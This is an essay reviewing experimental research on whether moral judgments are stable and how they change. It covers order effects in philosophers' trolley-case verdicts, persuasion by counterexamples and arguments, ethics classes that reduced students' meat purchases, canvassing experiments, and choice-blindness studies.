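Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the 2012 post, objected that working from verdicts to the principle behind them is the right way to do ethics, and that Schwitzgebel was presenting it as a fallacy. Anyone who favours reflective equilibrium will have some sympathy with this. Schwitzgebel replied that someone who rationalises may still arrive at a true principle and defend it well, but he was troubled that the principles changed with something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. The two positions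 are compatible, because a philosopher can follow a sound method for drawing principles from verdicts and still end up with a principle she would have rejected if she had read the cases in the reverse order.

### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their next study to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They contacted departments they had not approached before and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of them with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics and another 167 who counted it as an area of competence. The researchers used scenarios with runaway boxcars so that philosophers would recognise the type of problem at once and could guess what was coming next.

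Half of the participants answered without special instructions. The other half were told to reflect and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Everyone first judged the two boxcar cases in random order, then two cases like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

Across the whole sample, order changed the average rating of Switch from 3.2 to 4.2 and nearly doubled the share of people who scored Push and Switch equally. Ratings of the harsher cases changed less. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after Switch, and Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. Smaller experiments had found no effect in this direction, probably because a shift of 0.3 points on Push (d = 0.18) is hard to detect with a few dozen people.

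Philosophers were as susceptible to order effects as the other academics. The study had a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups in how much order affected their ratings, and it found none. Philosophers' equivalence ratings showed a slight trend towards smaller order effects (p = .08). The disease problems gave a similar result. On the first such problem they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32 percent when it was about lives saved, a gap of 47 points, compared with 40 for the other academics.

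The instruction to reflect led people to distinguish between the two trolley cases more often. Those who received it scored the cases equally 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who did not. But this happened in both orders, and the gap between the orders did not shrink.

Among the philosophers, 77 percent said they already knew both the trolley problem and the Doctrine, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20 percent claimed expertise on those issues. A third knew of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Order effects were no smaller in any of these groups. Among the professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent scored the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when Push or Drop did. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The difference between specialists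 and other philosophers was not statistically significant (p = .06) and was one of eleven such comparisons, so it does not show that specialising in ethics makes people more suggestible.

These figures also make it less likely that participants were learning from the first case, as Horne and Livengood suggest people may. Someone who has taught Push and Switch for years is unlikely to learn anything new about Switch by reading Push again.

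The effect on endorsing the Doctrine did not replicate. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59 percent endorsed it, compared with 62 percent of those who saw Push or Drop first. This three-point difference is the reverse of what was predicted, and its confidence interval runs from 12 points in the reverse direction to 6 points in the predicted one, which excludes the 16 points found in 2012. Unlike in 2012, half the participants in 2015 saw Drop instead of Push, half were told to reflect, everyone judged the disease problems just before the question about principles, and there were no cases about moral luck or about doing and allowing harm. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle anything. The 2012 effect may have been a fluke, and at best it depends on unidentified details of the questionnaire.

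Some responses about principles did change in 2015, but with the content of the cases rather than their order. The researchers asked whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better than, worse than or the same as harming them in a less personal way. Among philosophers, 32 percent of those who had read Drop answered "better", compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. Philosophers' support for the Doctrine did not reliably differ between Push and Drop, but non-philosophers endorsed it more often after Push (60 percent) than after Drop (50 percent). Pushing adds physical contact, which the Doctrine treats as irrelevant, so the non-philosophers may have used the Doctrine to justify a difference that it does not explain.

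### From groups to individuals

No philosopher judged the same pair of cases freshly in both orders, so these experiments cannot identify anyone whose answer depended on order, but they do limit how many such people there can be. Suppose a share p of a group would score two cases alike if Switch came first, and a share q would if Push came first. Let a be the share who would score them alike in both orders. Then p − a would do so only if Switch came first and q − a only if Push came first, so the share whose answer depends on order is p + q − 2a.

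The overlap a is at most the smaller of p and q, so at least |p − q| of the group answer differently depending on the order. The overlap is also at least 0, and at least p + q − 1 when p and q add up to more than 1, because the two sets of people must fit into the group. So at most min(p + q, 2 − p − q) answer differently. For the ethics specialists, p is 0.26 and q is 0.56, so between 30 and 82 percent answer differently. The same calculation applies to the two wordings of the disease problem.

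| Group and answer | Share under each order or wording | Fewest who answer differently | Most who answer differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in 2012, scoring the cases alike | 54% and 73% | 19% | 73% |
| Philosophers in 2012, endorsing the Doctrine | 62% and 46% | 16% | 92% |
| Philosophers in 2012, endorsing the Doctrine after two ordered pairs | 70% and 28% | 42% | 98% |
| Ethics specialists in 2015, scoring the cases alike | 26% and 56% | 30% | 82% |
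| Philosophers in 2015, choosing the gamble | 79% and 32% | 47% | 89% |
| Philosophers in 2015, endorsing the Doctrine | 59% and 62% | 3% | 79% |

These limits assume the percentages are exact. The specialists' row is based on only 99 people, and if they were split evenly between the two orders, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points.

The real share of specialists whose answers depend on order is probably much closer to the minimum than to the maximum. The maximum, 82 percent, assumes that no specialist would score the two cases alike in both orders. But some ethicists think that only the outcome matters, and the outcome is the same in both cases, so they have a reason to score them alike whichever comes first. The minimum is probably too low, however, because it assumes that nobody moves against the trend, and people whose answers fluctuate for no particular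 reason will sometimes do so.

Rini treats the gap between the groups as the share of philosophers affected by order. Using the figures on the Doctrine with two ordered pairs, she puts that share at 42 percent of all philosophers and 34 percent of ethicists, and infers that the remaining majority reported the view they already held. But the gap gives only the minimum share affected. The figures are compatible with a stable majority, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman had said themselves, but they don't establish one.

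Even if most philosophers' judgments were stable, this would not help an individual philosopher much because, as Rini observes, philosophers cannot tell by introspection whether they belong to that majority. Schwitzgebel adds that even if only a minority of verdicts depend on order, the risk becomes serious when an argument relies on several verdicts. If each of five verdicts had an independent 20 percent chance of depending on order, the chance that none of them did would be about one in three. He also expects that some people who resist order effects will be susceptible to other influences, such as their mood or the person they are talking to.

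### Whether philosophers know which verdicts are unstable

Rini's main objection to the 2012 study starts from philosophers' familiarity with the cases. If Peter Singer were asked whether we may let a child drown in front of us, or ignore distant poverty, he would not work out his answer afresh, because he has been defending it for decades. Philosophers who have taught the trolley problem should likewise remember what they think about it, whatever order a questionnaire puts the cases in. Since the order did affect their answers, Rini thinks the effect needs explaining before we can treat it as evidence against expertise.

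She considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been experts, since they reported their own qualifications online. Some may have answered too carelessly to notice that they knew the cases. Some may have had no settled view to report. In the first PhilPapers Survey, which asked philosophers for their positions on standard questions, 48 percent of those at the selected universities accepted outright either diverting the trolley or not diverting it. The rest gave answers ranging from leaning one way to saying there is no fact of the matter. A questionnaire that forces such people to choose will record an answer they would not use in an argument.

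The last possibility is that philosophers' verdicts change between occasions. Rini thinks even this would be harmless as long as they know it. A philosopher who knows that she finds the Doctrine plausible only on some days will not treat her latest opinion as a considered judgment, and the expertise defence covers only considered judgments. In a 2010 study of lay people, Jennifer Cole Wright found that order affected confident verdicts less than uncertain ones. If philosophers are at least as good as lay people at judging their own confidence, they may already be discounting their unstable verdicts.

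Schwitzgebel found the first two explanations unlikely. He and Cushman had recruited mostly by asking department heads to forward an email, and most of the philosophers responded within a few days. The median time on the first scenario was 40 seconds, which he thinks is enough for a thoughtful answer to a short case. He took the other two explanations more seriously, and designed the 2015 study's questions about familiarity and stable opinions after reading an early version of Rini's paper. Since philosophers who claimed a stable opinion showed order effects as large as those of philosophers who did not, he concluded that they largely lack the self-knowledge that would make the instability harmless.

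Rini replied that few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable unless someone explains that there is nothing wrong with it, so the question may have failed to separate the people who rely on these verdicts from those who do not. This is a fair criticism of a single question with a flattering answer. But it requires many philosophers to have misreported their opinions to look better, and if they also misjudge those opinions, it is hard to see how they would discount the right ones in their work. A commenter on the exchange questioned Rini's starting point, suggesting that memory may also be open to order effects, in which case recalling an old answer would not protect it.

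The subgroups were also too small to reliably detect a moderate advantage for some of them, so the 2015 data do not rule out that philosophers with truly settled views resist order effects better than others. But the data make it hard to believe that simply knowing the cases, or feeling sure about them, gives much protection. This is awkward for the notion of a considered judgment, since a philosopher who sincerely believes that a verdict is stable may be wrong.

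### Effects that philosophers resist

Philosophers' expertise could also be tested with irrelevant influences other than order, and the results for these are mixed. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in 2013 that philosophers, like lay people, judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it, but that the difference runs in opposite directions in the two groups. A second 2013 study, by Tobia, Stich and another colleague, reproduced the result, but more recent attempts to do so have failed.

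In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a larger, preregistered comparison of moral philosophers and lay people. They built a moral scenario around each of five known biases. In one, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and Carl can lure it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants rated whether Carl should make noises that will result in the five being saved, and the other half whether he should make noises that will result in the fisherman being killed. The other scenarios covered the disease problem, the difference between acting and observing, the way people assign costs to separate mental accounts, and the effect of adding an irrelevant option.

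Together, the five manipulations shifted the judgments of both groups. The shift was larger among lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem had the biggest effect and was the only manipulation that clearly moved the philosophers. Lay people also answered the shark case differently depending on whether the wording mentioned saving or killing, but the philosophers did not. With a looser statistical test, four of the five manipulations affected lay people and three affected philosophers, while the difference between acting and observing affected neither group.

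The philosophers' advantage on the shark case is the best evidence for expertise in these experiments, but it is not very secure. When Schwitzgebel asked about it, Wiegmann conceded that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects, although he would still bet on a successful replication. Another reader suggested that the word "killed" hints at a bad intention, so lay people were responding to something morally relevant. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead, and that philosophers would still have an advantage if they were better at reading the case.

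Horvath and Wiegmann consider their result "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted from the armchair which biases philosophers would escape. They suggest that experiments might eventually support a piecemeal version of the defence, on which philosophers resist one irrelevant factor better than lay people do under certain conditions, but are no better at resisting another. On the evidence so far, philosophy does not protect against order effects in trolley cases or the effect of wording in the disease problem. The shark case concerns wording, so it is not evidence that philosophy protects against order effects.

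### Fifteen seconds and a career

The forced delay was short. Philosophers and other academics who were told to reflect took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case and 66 over the second, compared with 49 and 34 seconds for the rest. An extra minute or so of thought did not reduce the order effect. This is little evidence about what happens when someone spends a term on the problem, writes out the arguments, has colleagues criticize them and revises her verdict on the first case in light of the second, none of which the questionnaire required.

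But many of the philosophers had been thinking about these cases for years, not just for fifteen seconds. The comparisons by familiarity and expertise were a rough test of the effect of those years. They are a weaker test than the delay because nobody was randomly assigned to become an ethicist, and people who go into ethics may be unusual to begin with. Still, if long familiarity with the cases made verdicts immune to order, we would expect some sign of it among philosophers who specialise in ethics.

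Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their result. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, or John Martin Fischer, who has written extensively on such cases, to change their minds about whether Push and Switch are equivalent because of the order they are presented in. Schwitzgebel has since said the same of Frances Kamm, another leading writer on the subject. There are probably too few experts at that level for an experiment. Schwitzgebel thinks their readers matter more, because the professors and graduate students who do not write about trolley problems decide which arguments become influential.

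Horne and Livengood, as well as a commenter, have also argued that order effects in a questionnaire are too artificial and short-lived to matter to philosophical work. Philosophers seldom read several cases in quick succession with no question in mind, and one more reading of Push is unlikely to change what a professor believes next month. Schwitzgebel agrees that the effects are short-lived but denies that this makes them harmless. He worries that a philosopher may lean one way on one occasion and the other way on another, without noticing either time.

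The order in which the literature introduced cases could also have a lasting influence on philosophers' judgments. Most philosophers accept redirecting the trolley in Loop, where the side track curves back toward the five and the one person's body stops the trolley. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that this may be only because Thomson introduced Loop alongside the ordinary trolley case. He gave undergraduates who had not yet heard of the standard case a version of Push and then a looping variant of it, and most of those who offered an opinion thought both killings were wrong. In an online test by Marc Hauser that counted only the first case each participant saw, participants split evenly on a looping case much like Thomson's.

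A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and Otsuka's variant was not Thomson's Loop. Replying to Otsuka's comment on the 2012 post, Schwitzgebel said that he and Cushman had looked briefly at published papers for a link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend, and had found nothing obvious. That check could easily have missed an effect, because authors choose the order after making up their minds, and it may not be the order in which they first met the cases. If Otsuka is right, decades of reflection may have entrenched the effect of that first order instead of correcting it.

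Rini proposed a more direct test. Researchers could ask the same philosophers about the same cases at two times, record how confident they are and let them answer "not sure". If philosophers changed verdicts that they had confidently called settled, the expertise defence would be seriously weakened. To her knowledge, nobody had tried this when she wrote.

The closest thing to long-run evidence is the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in November 2009 and again in October and November 2020. The second survey repeated all thirty original questions unchanged, including one on diverting a trolley. To compare the results fairly, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments similar to the 99 they had surveyed in 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers in those 100 departments, 648 completed the second survey.

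A comparison like this can show how opinion in a group of departments moved over eleven years, but not how many philosophers changed their minds. The two sets of respondents overlap only in part, since people retire, move and decline to answer. Even if the same people had answered both times, the totals would set only the limits derived above on that number. If 65 percent had favoured diverting the trolley in both years, anywhere from none to 70 percent of all respondents could have switched sides.

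To learn more, someone would have to match each philosopher's answers across the two surveys. Even then, it would be hard to tell philosophers who had met a better argument from those who just happened to answer differently that day, since eleven years leave plenty of time for both. A shorter interval, like the week Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong left between their two rounds with lay people, would separate them better. But it would be hard to find enough philosophers who have not already heard what the experimenters are looking for, since a third of them had by 2015.

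## How arguments from other people change moral views

Unlike the PhilPapers Surveys, persuasion experiments can separate the effect of an argument from day-to-day variation in people's answers, at least for groups. Researchers give the argument to some people and not to others, then compare their answers. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it comes from the argument or something that accompanied it. Other researchers now use this design to study language models.

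When nobody gives people an argument, reasons seem to explain few of their changes in moral judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave participants the same dilemmas three times. People who changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than the others to change it again in the third, which we would not expect if they had thought the case through and reached a conclusion. Some people said they had reflected further or talked to somebody about a case, but they accounted for only a small part of the changes.

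### Counterexamples to a principle

Most people agree that when lives are at stake, one should always use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. Almost everyone also thinks that a surgeon must not take one person's organs to save five dying patients, even though that would save the most lives. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether judging this case, known as Transplant, makes people agree less with the principle.

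Researchers asked 195 people online to judge six short stories. One group read Transplant last, and the control group never saw it. Everyone then rated the principle and five other statements on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it. About six hours later, 67 participants returned, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

Right after the stories, the Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did (d = 0.79). Six hours later the difference was d = 0.59, about 75 percent of its original size, and the apparent fading could easily be chance. Because so few people returned, the true later effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1. The people who dropped out had initially given ratings similar to those of the people who returned, so it is unlikely that only the persuaded came back.

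Six hours is a short time, but long enough to count against two other explanations. Any distress at imagining the operation should have faded by then, and someone who lowered her rating only to look consistent would have had to remember, hours later, which of several stories had been relevant.

Horne and colleagues repeated the experiment with 117 people who completed both parts, and added groups who rated the principle only after the delay. This time they reported the chance that a random member of the control group agreed with the principle more than a random member of the Transplant group, so 50 percent would mean no effect. Among people who rated the principle twice, the chance was 82 percent immediately and 80 percent after the delay. Among those who rated it only after the delay, it was 67 percent, so people revised their view even when they had not been asked about the principle earlier.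 Their revision may have been weaker, perhaps because stating a new opinion helps to fix it, but the difference between the two Transplant groups was not statistically significant (p = .12).

This result seems to conflict with the 2015 experiment on philosophers, in which the order of the cases did not affect endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. But everyone in that experiment had read both trolley cases before being asked about the Doctrine, whereas the control group here had never seen Transplant. Whether people endorse a principle may well depend on which cases they have considered, even if it does not depend much on the order of those cases.

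The participants became less confident in a principle when it conflicted with their verdict about a case, which is a small part of what reflective equilibrium requires. But they may never have believed the principle as stated. Horne and colleagues concede that some people might not have had killing an innocent person in mind when they agreed to "whatever means necessary", though they think most did. Lerner (2013) strengthens this worry by pointing out that people often endorse false universal claims, such as "All ducks lay eggs", although no male duck does. Someone who agrees that we should *always* save the most lives may likewise be endorsing a rule of thumb, and Transplant may only bring to mind an exception that they would already have accepted. Lerner uses this habit to argue that we should not favour the principle by default when it conflicts with a verdict.

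A person reflecting ideally would eventually have to consider Transplant. If she reads it early, she sooner makes a change that better reflection would require, unless she has good reason to distrust her judgment about the surgeon.

### Reasons for and against a verdict

A counterexample draws on a verdict that a person already holds, but to accept an argument against her verdict, she has to give it up. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether people are more willing to do so when the argument is a good one. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Most people condemn them. Some participants then read a strong argument that disgust at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding and so is no ground for condemning a couple who cannot conceive. Others read a weak argument that the act increases the amount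 of love in the world. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had two minutes to think before answering.

This result has not held up, although it is how we would hope people respond to arguments. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment twice with Czech students, using much larger samples and an analysis fixed in advance. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. Among 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, whether or not the students had time to think. Herec and colleagues conclude that the original pattern either does not exist or depends on some feature of the setting or the people. The first explanation is simpler, since they used the same story and delay.

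The story may also be a poor test of how people respond to arguments. Psychologists have used it to demonstrate moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a verdict while admitting they cannot defend it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that dumbfounding fell to about zero once they accounted for readers' beliefs about harm and about how to judge an act. A reader who thinks the affair will harm the siblings, whatever the story stipulates, need not answer an argument about inbreeding.

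Corral and Rutchick (2023) tested how arguments affect judgments about trolley cases. In each of two experiments with about 800 people, participants read either Switch or the footbridge case and then a list of eight arguments. They ticked the arguments they were considering and rated the act of sacrificing one person. The lists contained arguments against the usual verdict, arguments for it, or a mixture, and a control group read no arguments. On Switch, people who read opposing arguments or a mixture rated diverting the trolley as less permissible than the control group did, by at least a third of a standard deviation. On the footbridge case, a mixture did not change ratings, and a list made up entirely of arguments for pushing had a reliable effect in only one experiment. Arguments for the usual verdict did not change ratings in either case, probably because people already had them in mind.

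In a later experiment, Corral and Rutchick added two-minute waits. Waiting alone made no difference, but people who read the opposing arguments and then waited rated diverting the trolley at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for those who answered at once. The result only just reached significance (p = .049), so it is weak evidence for Paxton and colleagues' view that time to think matters, in a case where people hold their verdict less firmly.

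Arguments therefore affect much the same verdicts as case order does. Both shift the verdict on pulling the lever fairly easily and hardly change the verdict on pushing. If whether a verdict changes depends only on how firmly people hold it, then a verdict may survive a good argument for the same reason it survives a change in case order.

People also usually keep a moral choice once they have made it, even after reading reasons against it. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small, and most people kept their original answer whatever they read. The original choice predicted the final one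 far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. Stanley and others found the same preference on political issues, even after accounting for what people already knew and how new the reasons were to them. Many of those who read both sides and kept their position became more confident in it.

Stanley and colleagues interpret this as biased, motivated evaluation, but some of it may be less objectionable. Someone who chose an option because the reasons for it seemed stronger will naturally rate those reasons higher when she sees them again, and if she had already thought of the opposing reasons, reading them should not move her. It is harder to defend becoming more confident after reading good arguments on both sides.

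Corral and Rutchick's participants gave their first verdict after reading the arguments, while Stanley's gave theirs before. The timing may be why arguments had more influence in the trolley experiments, although the materials also differed. If it is, two people who consider the same arguments could end with different verdicts because only one of them gave a verdict before reading them.

In three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that participants who thought about their reasons took more account of moral rules (*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*). They gave no more or less weight to consequences, according to Kara-Yakoubian's (2025) summary, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Greene's dual-process theory would instead suggest a shift towards saving the greater number. The veil-of-ignorance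 exercise, by contrast, did lead people to give more weight to the greater good. The direction in which reflection moves a verdict seems to depend on which reasons come to mind, or which ones somebody suggests.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Study participants who read an argument on a screen are often paid to do so and spend only a few minutes on it. Students in a philosophy class read the argument beforehand, discuss it with other people and may expect to write about it. Schwitzgebel and the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied such classes to find out whether teaching changes what students do as well as what they think.

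The researchers worked with four large classes at the University of California, Riverside. According to Scientific American, half the students read an article on the ethics of factory-farmed meat, could watch an 11-minute video on the subject, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The other half did the equivalent for charitable giving. The researchers then examined campus dining receipts without the students' knowledge. They counted only purchases of at least $4.99, which would leave out most snacks and drinks.

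In a preliminary report, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) found that 43 percent of students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. The difference in average ratings was roughly d = 0.35. The two groups did not differ on the other ethical questions, including one about charitable giving, so the class on charity apparently did not change students' opinions about charity.

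The receipts covered 5,981 purchases by 476 students. In the charity group, 52 percent of purchases included meat both before and after the discussion. In the meat group, the share fell from 52 to 45 percent. UC Riverside (2020), announcing the published study of 1,332 participants, also gives 52 percent for the control group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, the researchers saw no sign of meat eating rising again in the two months they monitored.

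This study is unusual because it tracked purchases. Students who wanted to please the instructor might say that eating meat is wrong, but they didn't know that anyone was reading their receipts. However, the researchers picked a topic on which they expected students' opinions to be unsettled, and on which most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat. A class on abortion might change fewer minds. A student might also give up burgers because her friends did, without accepting any argument.

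Cokelet sees the result as evidence that reason can govern what at least some people do. Scientific American reports that he and his co-authors disagree about how much of the change came from the argument, the video or the teaching. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to find out with 730 more students. Everyone read and discussed an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. Half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms.

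Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. The video had no detectable effect on it, which suggests that the essay and discussion were enough to change opinions. Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that the students' dining-hall purchases changed in line with their opinions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also collected the receipts of 226 students who had not received the instruction. Those students' meat purchases stayed constant, which makes it more likely that the class caused the change in purchases. The rise in agreement, however, was measured only by comparing opinions before and after the class, so something else may have contributed to it.

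The longest follow-up is of a randomised trial by Andrew Jalil and colleagues at a college in Los Angeles. It tested a 50-minute lecture on how meat production contributes to climate change and on the health benefits of eating less meat. Students who heard the lecture were about five percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat. In a 2023 follow-up, the researchers reported a similar reduction that showed no sign of fading over three years.

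Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe both trials as showing the influence of ethical instruction, but the lecture presented facts rather than a moral argument. A student who already cared about the climate or her heart health could stop buying burgers without changing any moral view, and habit could keep her buying different food long after she forgot the lecture. So the change after the lecture, though it lasted longest, is the weakest evidence about moral judgment.

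A whole course should have more influence than a single session, but assigning students to courses at random is difficult. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 volunteers from an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 students who did not take it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated controversial practices, such as eating meat, abortion and withholding reparations for slavery, from 1 to 7. On the twelve issues that the course covered, the philosophy students' ratings moved 0.26 points more than the other students'. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides.

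The researchers measured how far each rating moved and ignored its direction, so this figure includes students who moved in opposite directions on the same issue. This measure suits a course that presents arguments on both sides, but it does not show whether the course brought the students closer to agreement.

The students also rated how much each judgment rested on intuition and how much on deliberation. Those who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation grew more confident without changing their views any more than others. Oktar and colleagues infer that philosophy changes minds mainly by leading people to doubt their intuitions. But a student who abandons a view she once found intuitive will naturally report that her new view is less intuitive, so the change of view could explain the change in the ratings. The researchers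 also had half of the philosophy students discuss how intuition can mislead. This made little difference, which counts somewhat against their explanation, though they note that the test may have been too small.

Neither group was a random sample, and students who choose moral philosophy may be more willing to reconsider their views. Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups in open-mindedness or initial views, which reduces this concern. They also cite meta-analyses of ethics courses, mostly for professionals, that found average effects of d = 0.29 across 38 studies of business ethics and d = 0.48 across 150 studies of science ethics. Many of those studies measured whether students notice ethical issues or give the answers their profession approves of, so the averages do not measure how much the courses change students' own moral convictions.

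### Conversations at the door

Unlike students, who choose to attend a class and expect it to challenge them, voters who open the door to a stranger have not asked to discuss anything, and many already have firm political loyalties. In 2014, *Science* published a study claiming that one conversation with a gay canvasser could raise support for same-sex marriage for most of a year. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who were planning similar work, found with Peter Aronow that the data were almost certainly fabricated, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2015.

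In an experiment Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, canvassers in Miami spoke for about ten minutes with 501 voters, either about transgender people or, for the control group, about recycling. In the first group, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people go through something similar. In later surveys, these voters felt warmer towards transgender people than the control group did, by around ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference was still there after three months. The surveys appeared to have nothing to do with the canvassing, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the canvasser.

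In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. One experiment, about unauthorised immigrants, compared two versions of the conversation. When canvassers only presented arguments, attitudes did not change. When they presented the same arguments but also exchanged personal experiences with the voter and listened without judgment, hostile attitudes fell by d = 0.08, and the effect lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, about transgender people, gave effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

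An effect of 0.08 would put the average person who had the conversation ahead of about 53 percent of those who did not. A campaign that reaches a million people might value that, but few voters would notice a change in themselves. The effect is also much smaller than the one in Miami. Publication bias may have inflated the Miami result, which came from fewer participants, but the difference may also come from the later experiments' different locations, canvassers and mix of topics.

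The more important result here is that arguments alone failed. The voters had probably heard the arguments about immigration many times, while the class on meat may have worked partly because the students had not considered Rachels's argument before. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a non-judgmental exchange of stories lowers people's resistance to persuasion. In later work they tested the parts of this exchange separately and found that hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned reduced prejudice most consistently. Asking people to imagine themselves in that position, or to recall a similar experience of their own, was less reliable.

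### Defending an answer one did not give

In all of these studies, someone else supplies the case, reason or story, but Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to make people persuade themselves. In a 2012 study, they gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with moral statements, some of them general principles and others about issues then in the news. When a participant turned back the pages, glue on the clipboard had pulled off a strip of paper, exposing new wording that reversed two of the statements. The participant's ratings had not changed, so for those two statements they now expressed the opposite of what the participant had meant.

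The experimenters then asked the participants to explain their answers. About two-thirds failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier. Failing to notice a mismatch between one's choice and its apparent result is called choice blindness.

Part of the explanation may be carelessness. People filling in a survey in a park while a stranger waits may have weak opinions on some of the statements and may assume they misread one. They can also say something plausible about a statement without believing it. A change of opinion that lasts after the conversation ends would be more telling.

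Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues studied political opinions in 2018. They asked 140 people for their opinions and secretly reversed some of the answers. One group only confirmed the answers, while the other also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the reversed answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the reversals, but those with more interest in politics did not.

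These findings are a problem for anyone who expects reasons to protect considered judgments. Giving reasons strengthened a view that the person had no grounds for beyond a false belief about her own past answer, even though giving reasons is supposed to show whether she has grounds. Schwitzgebel suspects some philosophers of fitting principles to verdicts that were driven by case order, but those philosophers at least start from verdicts they actually gave.

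### How large the changes are and how long they last

The studies measure different things in different units, so the following comparison is only rough.

| What people received | Who tested it | Change at first | Latest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transplant case | Horne and colleagues | Less agreement with a principle, d = 0.79 | d = 0.59 after about six hours |
| Arguments against the usual verdict on Switch | Corral and Rutchick | Diverting rated less permissible, d of 0.33 or more | Two minutes at most |
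| One class on the ethics of meat | Schwitzgebel and colleagues | 14 points more students condemn factory-farmed meat, 7 points fewer purchases with meat | No rebound in purchases over two months |
| A semester of moral philosophy | Oktar and colleagues | 0.26 points of extra movement on a 7-point scale | End of the semester |
| A lecture on climate and health | Jalil and colleagues | About 5 points fewer purchases with meat | Similar reduction over three years |
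| Canvassing with arguments and stories | Kalla and Broockman | Less hostile attitudes, d = 0.08 | Still present after at least four months |
| Reversed answers to defend | Strandberg and colleagues | Opinions closer to the reversed answers | Still present after one week |

The largest immediate effect was on views about an abstract principle that most participants had probably never had to apply. The smallest was on views about immigrants and transgender people, whom voters hear about constantly. This fits the earlier evidence that people's verdicts are easier to shift when they hold them less firmly. Effects on unsettled opinions are also less of a problem for the idea that reflection has an endpoint, because someone who has barely thought about a question loses little by starting from a different opinion.

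The studies do not show that small effects fade faster than large ones. The canvassing effect was the smallest in the table, and it lasted for months. The change in response to Transplant was ten times as large, but no one followed those participants past the evening. Horne and colleagues' second experiment also points to a weakness in repeated surveys. If telling a researcher about a new opinion helps make it last, people in a study may keep their new views longer than they would if nobody had asked.

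### Which changes a person would endorse

How long a change lasts does not show whether ideal reflection would preserve it. One test is whether a person would keep the new view after learning what caused it, since a well-informed person would know the cause. None of these studies tested this directly, but differences among the causes suggest some answers.

If somebody told Clara that she now doubts the principle because she read Transplant, she could probably reply without difficulty that the counterexample is her reason for doubting it. She might still ask who chose the case. The researchers picked it because almost everyone condemns the surgeon, and a different experimenter could have shown her a case in which refusing to sacrifice one person looks monstrous. Learning this should not make her disregard Transplant, but she should look for those other cases before she gives up the principle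 altogether.

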